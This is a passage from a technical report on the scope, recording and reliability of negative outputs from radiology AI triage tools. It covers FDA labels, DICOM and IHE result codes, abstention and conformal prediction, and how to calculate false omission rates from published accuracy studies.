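The hardest entry to fill in is whether the software used earlier examinations. According to FDA's summary, cmTriage groups images by examination, analyses them and returns one result for each examination. This suggests that it does not use earlier mammograms, but the summary does not say so directly. The federal rule for triage software, which Innolitics reproduces, requires labels to describe the patients, the users and the input images, but does not mention earlier examinations. A hospital cannot assume that all AI tools ignore them,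 because *Deep learning in chest radiography* (Singh, Kalra and colleagues, 2018) had already studied software that detects change between chest X-rays. If the manufacturer has not confirmed whether its software uses earlier examinations, the accurate entry is "unknown".

### Why triage labels exclude rule-out

Under the US legal definition (21 CFR 892.2080), radiological triage software does not mark a location on the image or remove cases from the reading queue, and the usual standard of care remains the default for every case. A product that allowed hospitals to leave negative scans unread would not fit this definition, so its manufacturer would need a different kind of authorisation.

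The evidence behind a clearance reflects the same limits. If a triage product misses a bleed but a radiologist still reads every scan, the patient loses only the benefit of being moved up the queue, so a fairly low standard of accuracy may be acceptable. Innolitics gives the acceptance criteria for two of the seven findings in a2z-Unified-Triage, bowel obstruction and free air (gas that has leaked into the abdomen), as sensitivity and specificity above 80%. A product that missed 19 of every 100 obstructions could pass. It could still be useful for ordering a queue, but its negative result would be a poor reason to leave a scan unread. It is also less safe to assume that a radiologist will catch what the product misses if radiologists search less carefully after a negative output, as the mammography experiments suggest they can.

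Labels word this restriction differently. The indications for CuraRad-ICH, another haemorrhage tool, explicitly exclude rule-out use, as Annalise's do. Those for a2z-Unified-Triage and Aidoc's 11-finding product do not use the phrase "rule out", but state that the software is not a diagnostic device and that clinicians are responsible for viewing the full images. The restriction comes from the device class, so in practice it applies even when the label does not mention "rule out".

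CuraRad-ICH's indications, as Innolitics reproduces them, also include a statement that the software is not intended to direct attention to anomalies other than acute haemorrhage. Most indications lack such a statement. A hospital could put this one almost unchanged into a scope statement.

### What reaches the clinician's screen

FDA wrote its 2022 letter because information from real-world use suggested that providers might not know the intended use of the software for blocked arteries. The agency reminded them that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage, and that relying on the software for diagnosis could lead to injury or death. The letter is evidence that this misunderstanding occurs, but it contains no figures to show how often. FDA also advised anyone unsure which arteries a product covers to read the label or contact the manufacturer, but a radiologist is unlikely to do either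 during a shift.

When Annalise's software finds nothing, its viewer displays "No AI findings detected". The *Annalise Enterprise User Guide* lists 124 chest X-ray findings and 130 head CT findings in the last 23 of its 81 pages. Users can open the guide through a Help button. A window also prompts new users to read it, but they can tick a box to stop the prompt from reappearing. The *Annalise CXR Viewer User Training Materials* show a different message for an empty result, "No Priority Findings", which could leave a reader wondering whether the software had found something less urgent.

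The software does show other parts of the scope on screen. For chest X-rays, users can display the images that it analysed. If the patient is too young or the scan is of an unsupported type, it shows an error message instead of a negative result. It can check these limits automatically because the patient's age and the type of image are in the file. It cannot check whether the doctor is worried about a condition that is not on its list, so the doctor has to remember that limit.

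At the health screening centres in *Concordance rate of radiologists and a commercialized deep-learning solution for chest X-ray*, radiologists received a coloured map and a score from Lunit's software only when the score was above 15%.

The petition to FDA proposed that exempt products give users access to the instructions from within the software, and the American College of Radiology supported this. Annalise's product already does it through a Help button. Such access would help a clinician who has a question about scope, but would do little for one who wrongly assumes that the software checked everything. A hospital could find out how common that assumption is by asking its radiologists to write down what each of their tools looks for.

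### Narrow and broad tools

Manufacturers are covering more findings. FDA cleared a2z-Unified-Triage, which covers seven conditions, in November 2025. *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (Imaging Technology News, 2025) reports the company's statements that no US triage product had previously covered five of them and that it planned to add more. Aidoc's 11-finding product followed less than two months later. The two lists share only diverticulitis and small bowel obstruction, so a hospital using both would check for 16 different findings. Only Aidoc's list includes appendicitis, only a2z's includes pancreatitis, and neither includes cancer.

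Annalise's chest X-ray tool is much broader, covering 124 findings, but its US triage versions cover only five, according to Nuance's *Annalise Enterprise CXR Triage* (2024).

One argument for a longer list is that many clinicians will assume "the AI checked the scan", whatever the label says, and each added finding makes that assumption more accurate. A patient with pancreatitis is also better off with software that looks for pancreatitis. And a radiologist using one broad tool doesn't have to remember the separate limits of ten narrow ones.

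Although a tool that covers more findings would omit fewer, its omissions would be harder to notice. A radiologist can remember a list of four types of bleeding, or even seven abdominal conditions, but probably not 124 findings. Every alert from a haemorrhage tool also makes its narrow purpose obvious. A tool that reports on the heart, lungs, bones and medical tubes in the same image seems more like a colleague who has read the whole X-ray, so radiologists may read more into the absence of a finding from its report.

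A long list of findings can also hide differences in accuracy between them. *Machine Learning Augmented Interpretation of Chest X-rays*, a review of 46 studies, reported an average AUC of 0.96 for a model with 124 findings and 0.77 for one with 72. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case with the finding higher than a random case without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) A longer list therefore need not mean lower accuracy, but these averages don't show how well the software detects any particular finding. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs* compared an early version of Annalise's tool with radiologists' reports on 1,404 trauma cases, using CT as the reference standard. The software was better at detecting collapsed lungs, but the radiologists were better at detecting fractures of the collarbone, shoulder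 blade and upper arm. A radiologist who deferred to the software's negative output on those fractures would be relying on the less accurate reader.

Longer lists probably help patients overall, because the added detections are real and the extra over-reading is so far only plausible. Researchers could measure the over-reading directly by giving two groups of radiologists the same X-rays and telling one group that the AI checks for five findings and the other that it checks for 124. Some of the X-rays would show an abnormality that is on neither list. If the second group missed more of those abnormalities, the longer list would have a drawback that accuracy studies cannot detect.

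In the meantime, the scope statement for a narrow tool need only list what the software looks for. For a broad tool, a short list of what it omits or detects poorly would be more useful than a list of 124 findings.

Version 4 of Lunit's software flags an X-ray as normal only if it detects none of the 12 target findings and a second algorithm then classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence. The software can therefore detect no target findings in an X-ray and still not flag it as normal, a distinction that most negative outputs do not make.

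### Three screening examples

In screening, the person tested often has no symptoms and may get no other examination, which makes an over-read negative more harmful.

The scope of software that checks retinal photographs only for diabetic retinopathy can depend on the patient's history as well as on the disease. When FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018, it advised against using the software for people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, or for those who had already had laser treatment, surgery or injections in the eye. These may not be visible in a photograph. If the clinic doesn't ask about symptoms, the software can return a clear negative for someone who should have gone straight to an eye specialist.

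In its 2021 screening guidelines, the World Health Organization recommended that programmes may use software in place of human readers to check chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. Software that returns only a tuberculosis score will not report a lung tumour or an enlarged heart, which a human reader might notice. Tuberculosis can also affect the spine or lymph nodes without affecting the lungs. A suitable entry would be "tuberculosis in the lungs only; no other lung or heart disease assessed".

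A tool that classifies a photograph of one skin lesion covers only that lesion. Aldridge and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of a full clinical examination*, found that a skin cancer clinic would miss one in three melanomas, the most dangerous common type of skin cancer, if it examined only the lesions that prompted referral. Even perfectly accurate software could therefore miss melanomas elsewhere on the skin. The report of a negative result should specify which lesion was photographed and whether anyone has examined the rest of the skin.

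### A scope statement for one CT scan

Suppose a 67-year-old with abdominal pain has a CT scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis with contrast. The hospital runs four triage products on the scan: a2z-Unified-Triage and three from Aidoc, one for 11 body findings, one for aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) and one for incidental pulmonary embolism. All four complete their analysis and flag nothing.

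The statement should combine the lists by organ, since the doctor needs to know whether the software checked for appendicitis and has little use for knowing which company's product checked for it. It should also name omissions a doctor might not expect.

> **AI triage flagged none of the findings below. This does not rule them out, and a radiologist must read the whole scan.**
>
> **Findings sought**
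> - Bowel: small or large bowel obstruction, appendicitis, diverticulitis, ischaemia or gas in the bowel wall, free air
> - Other organs: acute cholecystitis, acute pancreatitis, hydronephrosis, obstructing kidney stone, abscess, injury to the liver, spleen or kidneys
> - Blood vessels: unruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm, aortic dissection, incidental pulmonary embolism
> - Bones: pelvic fracture
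>
> **Not sought:** anything else, including tumours, pneumonia, collapsed lung, ruptured aneurysm and fractures outside the pelvis
>
> **Body region:** abdomen and pelvis; in the chest, only the aorta and the lung arteries
>
> **Patient:** aged 67, within the age range of all four products; scan ordered for abdominal pain, not for suspected pulmonary embolism
>
> **Acquisition:** CT with contrast, 3 mm slices
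>
> **Earlier examinations:** not used; no comparison with the CT of 12 May 2025
>
> **Software:** [names and version numbers of the four products]

FDA's summaries of the two abdominal products do not mention earlier scans, so the entry on earlier examinations assumes that the manufacturers have confirmed it. The list of findings depends on both the scan and the software. If the same patient had the scan without contrast, the hospital would have to remove aortic dissection and pulmonary embolism, leaving 16 of the 18 findings. Nine of those 16 would depend solely on Aidoc's 11-finding product, and the hospital would have to ask Aidoc which of them it had tested without contrast before including them.

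## Recording whether the analysis ran and when to withhold a negative

The scope statement for the 67-year-old with abdominal pain would be false if one of the four products had failed to finish its analysis. Before attaching such a statement to a result, a hospital needs a record of what each product did with the scan. It also needs a rule for withholding a negative when the analysis finished but the images were poor or unusual, or the score was too close to the cutoff.

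### Completion codes for mammography software

Hospitals store and exchange medical images in DICOM, a standard that also covers software-generated reports. Its report format for mammography detection aids includes a summary code for the whole analysis. FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health records, lists the five possible codes with their definitions.

| Code | Official label | Is it a negative result? |
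|---|---|---|
| 111241 | All algorithms succeeded; without findings | Yes, for the algorithms attempted |
| 111242 | All algorithms succeeded; with findings | No |
| 111243 | Not all algorithms succeeded; without findings | Only for the algorithms that succeeded |
| 111244 | Not all algorithms succeeded; with findings | No, and the failed algorithms might have found more |
| 111245 | No algorithms succeeded; without findings | No, because no algorithm finished |

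Three of the five labels end in "without findings", but only 111241 describes a complete negative. A viewer that shows an empty panel for all three would hide the distinction the codes were designed to record.

Even 111241 does not show that every available check was run, because "all algorithms" means only those the software attempted. According to DICOM's *Mammography CAD (Informative)* (2024), the report does not list detections that the software did not attempt. Suppose a hospital has switched off a product's search for masses, leaving only its search for calcifications (specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer). The product could still return 111241, and the report would list one successful detection without mentioning masses. A radiologist would notice the omission only by remembering what the full list should contain.

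DICOM's *Mammography CAD SR Examples* (2026) includes a complete negative report, in which the software runs two detectors on the four standard views and finds nothing. The report gives the name and version of each detector and a reference to every image it analysed, so an investigator could check later whether the software used the right images. A separate entry for further analysis, such as matching a spot in one view with a spot in another, is marked "Not Attempted", without listing the analyses the software left out.

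The same example shows how a code can mislead. Its title refers to mass detection, but the coded entry is "Mammography breast density", which to radiologists normally means the proportion of dense tissue in the breast. Someone with only the codes could not be sure that the software had looked for masses, so the coded record still needs a plain list of findings beside it.

### "Not suspected" and "not performed"

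For other kinds of scan, the main specification comes from IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise), which publishes detailed instructions, called profiles, for using standards such as DICOM. Under IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* (2022), software that detects a clot in the lung arteries stores a pair of codes, "Finding" and "Pulmonary embolism". If it detects none, it stores "Clinical finding not suspected" and "Pulmonary embolism". One purpose of storing the negative is to help the radiologist distinguish a scan on which the software found nothing from one it never analysed.

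DICOM also has a pattern in which software records the embolism as a finding and then attaches the modifier "Absent". IHE did not adopt it for this profile. A program that overlooked the modifier would read a negative result as positive. The pattern IHE chose puts the negation in the first code and ties each negative to a named condition. If Aidoc's 11-finding product followed the profile and flagged nothing, it would store 11 pairs of codes, and a viewer could use them to list the findings the product had looked for.

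IHE classes a failed or unattempted analysis as a workflow status, not a clinical result. It leaves these cases to a companion profile, AI Workflow for Imaging, which creates a task record for each analysis. The task record can show that the analysis failed, but systems don't usually keep these records for long after the task ends. If an analysis partly succeeds, the software may store the results it has, and the details of the failure belong in the task record. DICOM has a code for partial success, but IHE gives no specific guidance on using it.

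| What happened | Mammography report | IHE profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis finished, nothing found | 111241 | Stored result: condition "not suspected" |
| Part of the analysis failed, nothing found | 111243 and a list of what failed | Possibly some stored results; failure in the task record |
| The whole analysis failed | 111245 and a list of what failed | No stored result; failure in the task record |
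| Nobody requested the analysis | No report | No stored result, and perhaps no task record |

IHE's division suits radiologists less well than engineers. An engineer can reasonably separate a software crash from the results because it is not a fact about the patient, but a radiologist needs to see it when and where they see the result. The mammography format, though more than 20 years old, handles this better because it stores failures in the same document as findings. IHE expects mammography products to keep using that format.

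### How a failed analysis becomes a blank panel

Suppose that the 70-year-old who fell moves during the head CT, and that the hospital's haemorrhage software cannot process the images.

1. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and a workflow program creates a task for the haemorrhage software.
2. The software starts, fails and updates the task record to show the failure.
3. It has no clinical result, so it stores nothing in the archive.
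4. The radiologist opens the scan. The viewer searches the archive for AI results, finds none and leaves the panel blank.
5. The workflow program later deletes the task record.

At step 4, the information that would explain the blank panel still exists, but in a system that the viewer does not query. A hospital could add a program that detects failed tasks and notifies the viewer. IHE mentions this option but does not require it. After step 5, an investigator asking why the AI did not flag a bleed would find no result and, unless somebody had kept a log, no record of the failure.

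The panel can also be blank when the software has found something. IHE anticipates that radiologists might set confidence thresholds below which the viewer does not display a result. If the software detected a possible bleed with confidence below the threshold, the viewer would hide it, and the radiologist would see the same blank panel as after a crash.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a consultation draft for British hospitals, instead adds a scan to the radiologists' reading list only after the AI platform sends a message that it has finished. The College calls this message essential for patient safety. It would largely prevent radiologists from mistaking a pending analysis for a negative one. The draft also requires the platform to list the abnormalities the algorithms evaluated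 in each scan, with the sensitivity and specificity for each, which would supply much of a coverage statement automatically.

However, the draft defines no matching message for a failed analysis. If the software crashes and never sends a completion message, an emergency scan could be left off the reading list, which is more dangerous than a blank panel. A hospital that adopts this design needs a time limit, after which the scan joins the list anyway with the status "AI analysis not completed". The proposed completion code also has a general meaning of "some but not all results available", so the code alone cannot distinguish a full analysis from a partial one.

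### How far products support the standards

IHE revised the AI Results profile in August 2025, but its *Radiology (RAD) Domain* page still lists the profile under trial implementation, the stage at which companies build and test a profile before IHE finalises it. In notes from February 2026, IHE's radiology committee recorded that 13 companies had tested the profile between 2022 and 2025, and warned that differences in how companies use it might force a change that breaks existing products. The tests show that some companies can exchange results in the agreed format, but not how many hospitals have switched the feature on.

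The companion workflow profile, which covers failed analyses, is further behind. IHE published it in August 2020 and has not revised it. The committee noted in late 2024 that too few companies had implemented it, and in February 2026 again decided to wait for more experience. A hospital today is therefore more likely to find a product that can store "not suspected" in a standard form than one that can report a failure that way.

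A result can be stored without being visible to the radiologist. The review *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* found that support for structured AI results varies between image viewers, and that some systems still rely on secondary captures, which are pictures of the result. The Royal College of Radiologists accepts secondary captures for now but prefers structured results. A radiologist can read "no haemorrhage suspected" in a picture, but other software cannot easily count such pictures or compare them with later diagnoses.

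A hospital buying the product can test all of this without reading the specifications. It could send the product a normal scan, a scan with half its images missing and a scan of the wrong body part, then disconnect the product and send a fourth scan. If any two of the four results look the same on the radiologist's screen, the hospital has found a problem to fix before patients depend on the display.

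### Images too poor to judge

A finished analysis can still be a weak basis for a negative result. The system can then abstain, giving neither a positive nor a negative. The simplest form is an image-quality gate, which withholds a result when the image fails a check for problems such as blur or poor lighting. Some sepsis models similarly return "indeterminate", and pathologists check that a specimen contains enough tissue to judge.

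The best figures come from retinal screening. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026) reports that IDx-DR could grade 96.1% of the 900 patients in the trial that led to its US authorisation, leaving about one in 25 without a grade. In the iPredict-DR trial, photographs were inadequate for only eight of 871 people.

Gradable photographs can be much harder to obtain in routine clinics. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* covers 4,537 patients from 45 clinical sites. The software rated the photographs of 20.9% of patients as ungradable for retinopathy, while human graders who examined the same photographs rejected 13.1%. Poor photography explains much of the gap between this study and the American trials, but the software was also stricter than the graders and withheld a result from at least 351 patients whose photographs a person could have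 graded.

The opposite error, accepting a photograph that cannot be graded, is more dangerous. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, staff at a community health centre in India photographed 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of them ungradable, but the software accepted 46 of those 50. The 46 included all 21 ungradable eyes with cataracts, which cloud the lens and blur the view of the retina. A patient with a cataract could therefore receive "retinopathy not detected" from a photograph in which an expert could not see the retina properly, and go home with two untreated eye diseases.

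The ungradable rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether a gate works. A rate of 0.6% could mean that the photographs were excellent or that the gate rejects almost nothing. Buyers need to know how many images the software accepted but experts rejected, and how many it rejected but experts accepted.

They also need to know how a study counted the patients who received no result. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which nearly 31 studies had left ungradable images out of their results. Suppose 100 people in a clinic have retinopathy that needs treatment, 20 of them have ungradable photographs, and the software flags 72 of the other 80. A study that leaves out the 20 would report a sensitivity of 90%. A clinic that sends the 20 home would find 72% of the people who need treatment, and a clinic that refers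 them all to a specialist would find 92%. Both clinics use the same software, so what they do when it gives no result matters as much as the accuracy of its negatives.

### Images unlike the training data

A sharp image can still be unsuitable. A head CT of a patient who has had part of the skull removed would pass a check for blur, but the software's training data may not have included any such scans. The software would still produce a score, because a neural network outputs a number for any image of the right size and format.

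Fixed rules catch obvious cases, such as when Annalise's software rejects a patient who is too young. For less obvious ones, developers can measure how far an image lies from the training images. The network converts each image into a list of numbers describing its features, and the system abstains if the new list is too far from those of the training set. The developer has to choose the limit, and a strict one will reject many patients whose scans are unusual in harmless ways.

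Hospitals can apply a related test to a month of scans to check whether a new scanner or a change in patients has made the images different from those in the validation study. One such test trains a second model to tell the old data from the new. If that model does better than chance, the two sets differ. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluated this test and another on business data from the period of the COVID-19 pandemic. Both tests detected a change in every prediction task, but neither could distinguish the tasks in which the model's stated uncertainty had become badly wrong from those in which it had remained reliable.

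Business data differ greatly from head CTs, but the same difficulty probably applies to medical images. A new scanner changes every image a little, and most of those changes may not affect which bleeds the software misses. Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, cite evidence that computers can still identify which dataset a mammogram came from after identical preprocessing. A sufficiently sensitive detector could therefore label every image from a new hospital as unfamiliar. Such an alarm is a good reason to retest the software on local cases, but it is weak evidence that the software's negatives are wrong.

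### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for deciding when a model's output is too uncertain to support one answer. It returns a set of labels that remain plausible. For a haemorrhage tool, the set could contain "bleed", "no bleed" or both, and the system should abstain if it contains both.

The method needs calibration cases, which are cases with known answers that the developer did not use for training. It then works in four steps.

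1. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the correct label from 1. The result, called a nonconformity score, is high when the model was badly wrong.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate, α. With *n* calibration cases, calculate (*n* + 1) × (1 − α) and round up to a whole number, *k*.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the *k*th as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, calculate the score that each label would have if it were correct, and keep every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

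Suppose a hospital has 19 calibration scans and accepts an error rate of 10%. Then *k* is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th score is 0.70 and the 19th is 0.91, the threshold is 0.70. Three new patients would have these results.

| Model's probability of a bleed | Score for "bleed" | Score for "no bleed" | Labels kept | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.08 | No bleed | Negative |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Both | Abstain |
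| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Bleed | Positive |

A tool with an ordinary cut-off of 0.50 would have given the second patient a negative result. Conformal prediction withholds that result because the model made errors of that size too often on the calibration cases.

The method guarantees mathematically that the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 1 − α, here 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, although a bad one will keep both labels for most patients. The method assumes only exchangeability, which means roughly that the new patient could just as well have been one of the calibration patients.

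The guarantee also holds only on average over all patients. If 5% of patients have a bleed, a system that keeps the correct label for every healthy patient would be right for 95% of patients, above the promised 90%, even if it missed every bleed. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed with real images that the guarantee does not hold for individual groups of diagnoses.

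Even the average may not hold if the disease becomes more or less common. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 60% of patients with a bleed and 92% of those without. They would then contain it for 90.4% of patients in a clinic where 5% have a bleed, but for 84% in a trauma centre where 25% do, even with the same model and image quality. The same paper recommends adjusting the calibration group to match the expected mix of diagnoses, which works only if the hospital knows that mix in advance.

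Differences between scanners can also undermine exchangeability. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of methods for analysing brain scans, reports that magnet strength, manufacturers' settings and patients' characteristics differ between research sites, so calibration at one site does not carry over to another. It recommends giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new site's patients, and calibrating separately for each important group.

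Separate calibration is the most relevant remedy for negative outputs. If the hospital calibrates the label "bleed" using only scans that contain a bleed, the guarantee becomes that at most 10% of bleeds will lose that label, so at most 10% will receive a false negative. A 10% limit requires at least nine bleeds for calibration, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. With exactly 99, the threshold is set by the bleed to which the model assigned the lowest probability. If that probability was 0.02, only patients with a probability below 0.02 could receive a negative result, and the system might abstain on most of the others.

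### Using the AI's certainty to choose who reads

Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center tested abstention on 41,469 screening mammograms from 15,522 Dutch women. The Radiological Society of North America describes the study in a press release, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). In the Dutch programme, two radiologists read every mammogram. The team simulated a system in which the AI alone decided whether to recall a woman if its assessment was certain, and two radiologists decided if it was not.

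The AI produced a probability of cancer and a separate measure of uncertainty. The best measure was the entropy of the average probability in the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when a probability is 50% and falls towards zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. The team chose the cut-offs using half of the women and tested them on the other half.

The AI was certain about 38% of the mammograms, so radiologists had 38% fewer to read. The arrangement would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI performed better on the mammograms it was certain about (AUC 0.96) than on the rest (0.87). It could be certain that a woman had cancer as well as that she did not, so cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain one (8.6).

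Two of the cancers in the study show the benefit of abstaining. The AI gave scores of 40 and 44 to invasive cancers in a 67-year-old and a 63-year-old, too low for an AI working alone to recall either woman. But its uncertainty was high (0.86 and 0.98), so the arrangement would have sent their mammograms to radiologists, who had recalled both women in the original screening.

The study was retrospective and used decisions that radiologists made from 2003 to 2018, when they read a normal mix of cases without this AI. In a real programme, they would know that they were receiving only mammograms that the AI had found difficult. This could make them more careful or more willing to recall patients, and the simulation cannot show which. According to Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the team is planning a prospective study.

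### The cost of abstaining often

When an AI abstains, someone else has to review the case. In the Dutch simulation, radiologists still had to read 62% of the mammograms, and these were the harder ones, so the time saved may be less than 38%. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the mammograms about which the AI was uncertain, so handing over a difficult case does not guarantee a correct answer.

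The burden is also uneven, because younger women with dense breasts were more likely to receive an uncertain score. In a programme with two radiologists available, these women would get the reading everyone gets now. In a clinic with no specialist on site, an abstention means another appointment, which patients who have trouble travelling may not attend.

Stricter safety requirements reduce the number of cases that software can clear as negative. Shafie and colleagues trained software to remove clearly negative mammograms from radiologists' workload while keeping nearly all the cancers for human reading. They trained one version on American and Australian mammograms and tested it on a Canadian set. It could remove only 13% of cases with a target of keeping 98% of cancers, and 20% with a target of 95%. About 2.5% of the Canadian cases were cancers, so if the software exactly met both targets,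 the looser one would miss roughly one more cancer for every 90 additional mammograms removed. A conventionally trained version, trained and tested on separate mammograms from the Canadian set, could not meet either target.

Methods that adapt to changing data have the same trade-off. In the study of pandemic business data, an adaptive form of conformal prediction restored the promised coverage after a severe change by returning sets with so many labels that they were much less useful. A tool with only two labels would have to abstain on a large share of patients to do the same.

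IHE's list of outcomes covers positive, negative, failed, unattempted and partial analyses, but not analyses that finish and leave the case too uncertain to call. If a product stores no result for these cases, the radiologist sees the same blank panel as after a crash and may take it for the negative that the system withheld. The record should therefore have a separate status for abstention and include the reason, because a blurred image needs to be retaken, while an ambiguous one needs to be read by an expert.

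### Why confident errors escape

Abstention helps only with errors that the model scores as uncertain. In the Dutch simulation, the new arrangement would have missed one cancer that radiologists found, a ductal carcinoma in situ (an early form confined to the milk ducts) in a 52-year-old woman. The AI gave her mammogram a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which was low enough to count as certain, so no radiologist would have seen it. In the original screening, the first radiologist also rated it normal, and the woman was recalled only because a second radiologist disagreed.

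Verboom noted that neural networks tend to be overconfident, which is why her team measured uncertainty separately from the probability of cancer. But that measure still comes from the same model and the same image, so if the model has not learned to recognise a certain kind of faint calcification, nothing in its calculations will mark the image as difficult.

Conformal prediction is designed to allow a share of such errors. In the example with 19 calibration scans, the model gave the correct label of one scan a probability of 0.09, and that error falls within the 10% allowed by the threshold of 0.70. If that scan contained a bleed, the next patient with a similar scan would receive a confident negative.

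## Calculating the chance that a negative is wrong

Abstention misses some confident errors, so a clinician who receives a negative needs to know how often negatives are wrong. The share that are wrong is the false omission rate (FOR), which is one minus the negative predictive value (NPV). In the iPredict-DR trial, 31 of 633 negatives were wrong, an FOR of about one in twenty.

### From sensitivity to the false omission rate

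The calculation needs the sensitivity, the specificity and the prevalence, which is the share of tested patients who have the condition. For example, a system with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity might test 10,000 patients, of whom 20% have the condition. It would miss 5% of the 2,000 patients with the condition, or 100 people. It would correctly give a negative result to 90% of the other 8,000, or 7,200 people. Of the 7,300 negative results, 100 would be wrong, so the false omission rate (FOR) would be 100 ÷ 7,300, or 1.4%.

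With prevalence *p*, sensitivity *Se* and specificity *Sp*, the general formulas are

FOR = *p* × (1 − *Se*) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *Se*) + (1 − *p*) × *Sp*]

NPV = 1 − FOR.

The same system gives very different results as the prevalence changes.

| Prevalence | Wrong negatives per 10,000 patients | Correct negatives | FOR | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 8,910 | 0.06% (1 in 1,800) | 99.94% |
| 20% | 100 | 7,200 | 1.4% (1 in 73) | 98.6% |
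| 50% | 250 | 4,500 | 5.3% (1 in 19) | 94.7% |

The calculation is quicker with odds, which are the number of patients with the condition divided by the number without it. A negative result multiplies the odds by (1 − *Se*) ÷ *Sp*, known as the negative likelihood ratio. For this system the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.90, or 1/18. At a prevalence of 50%, the odds start at 1 to 1 and fall to 1 to 18, which is the same as the 1 in 19 chance in the table. The odds fall eighteenfold in every row, so the ratio describes the detector better than the NPV, which depends just as much on who was tested.

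### Why a high NPV can mean little

A program that returned "negative" for every patient, without analyzing any images, would have an NPV of 99% if 1% of patients had the condition. An NPV is therefore informative only when compared with the percentage of patients who don't have the condition.

The prevalence of cancer in breast screening is very low. Imaging Technology News' *AI Helps Achieve Higher Negative Predictive Value, Recall Rates* (2025) describes a study of 26,693 screening mammograms by a team at the University of California, Los Angeles. When the team counted only "elevated risk" as a positive result, commercial AI software found 74.4% of the cancers and had an NPV of 99.8%. Radiologists found 88.6% and had an NPV of 99.9%. The recall rates imply that roughly 0.6% of the examinations involved a cancer, so the program that ignores the images would have had an NPV of about 99.4%.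 Although the software's NPV was only 0.1 percentage points below the radiologists', its negatives were wrong about 2.4 times as often, as calculated from the sensitivities and specificities.

The same effect occurs in head CT, with more serious consequences. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compares three haemorrhage tools on the same 3,902 emergency scans from a Stockholm hospital, 4.5% of which showed a bleed. Two of the manufacturers asked to remain anonymous.

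| | Sensitivity | NPV | Wrong negatives | Reduction in the odds of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 61.4% | 98.2% | 68 of 3,689 (1 in 54) | 2.5-fold |
| Tool B | 63.6% | 98.3% | 64 of 3,696 (1 in 58) | 2.7-fold |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 99.5% | 17 of 3,704 (1 in 218) | 10-fold |
| "Negative" for every scan | 0% | 95.5% | 176 of 3,902 (1 in 22) | None |

Tool A missed 39% of the bleeds, but its manufacturer could truthfully advertise an NPV of 98%. A buyer comparing only NPVs would see a gap of 1.3 percentage points between the worst and best tools, even though a negative from the worst tool was four times as likely to be wrong.

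An even weaker detector can have a higher NPV. In *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Radiographs*, a study of emergency patients, the software found only 33.3% of lung nodules but had an NPV of 98.9%. Nodules were present in 2.55% of patients. (These three figures do not quite fit together, since that sensitivity and prevalence allow an NPV of at most 98.3%. The software also had a "doubtful" category, which the researchers probably left out when they calculated accuracy. Half of its doubtful nodules were real.)

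The odds also help when a doctor has reason to think a patient's risk is above average. If the doctor puts the chance of a bleed at 30% before the scan, a negative from the Aidoc tool lowers it to about 4%, or 1 in 25. The hospital-wide figure of 1 in 218 would be far too low for that patient.

### Using accuracy figures from another hospital

Developers often test software on sets in which about half the scans contain a bleed. A hospital can put the sensitivity and specificity from such a study into the formula with its own prevalence, but the result may underestimate the chance that a negative is wrong.

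*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) tested version 1.0 of RAPID ICH on 844 emergency scans from a Danish hospital, where the prevalence was 7.5%. It cites an earlier study of the same version with a prevalence of 52%, a sensitivity of 95.6% and a specificity of 95.3%. Those figures give a false omission rate (FOR), the share of negatives that are wrong, of 4.8% for the earlier study. At the Danish prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a FOR of 0.37%, or about 1 in 270. The Danish study found that 8 of 586 negatives were wrong, which is 1.4%, or 1 in 73.

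The prediction failed because sensitivity and specificity also changed, to 87.3% and 74% in Denmark. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, 94.4%, is below the earlier result. Seven of the eight missed bleeds were about 6 mm or smaller, so the earlier set may have contained more large, obvious ones. This hospital also used 5 mm slices from a single scanner.

Medical AI often loses accuracy in new settings. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of deep-learning studies in which performance fell by an average of 6% on data from outside the original source, and results ranged from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. The formula corrects for a difference in prevalence but not for this loss, so a FOR calculated from someone else's accuracy figures is provisional until the hospital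 has counted its own errors.

### Which examinations to divide by

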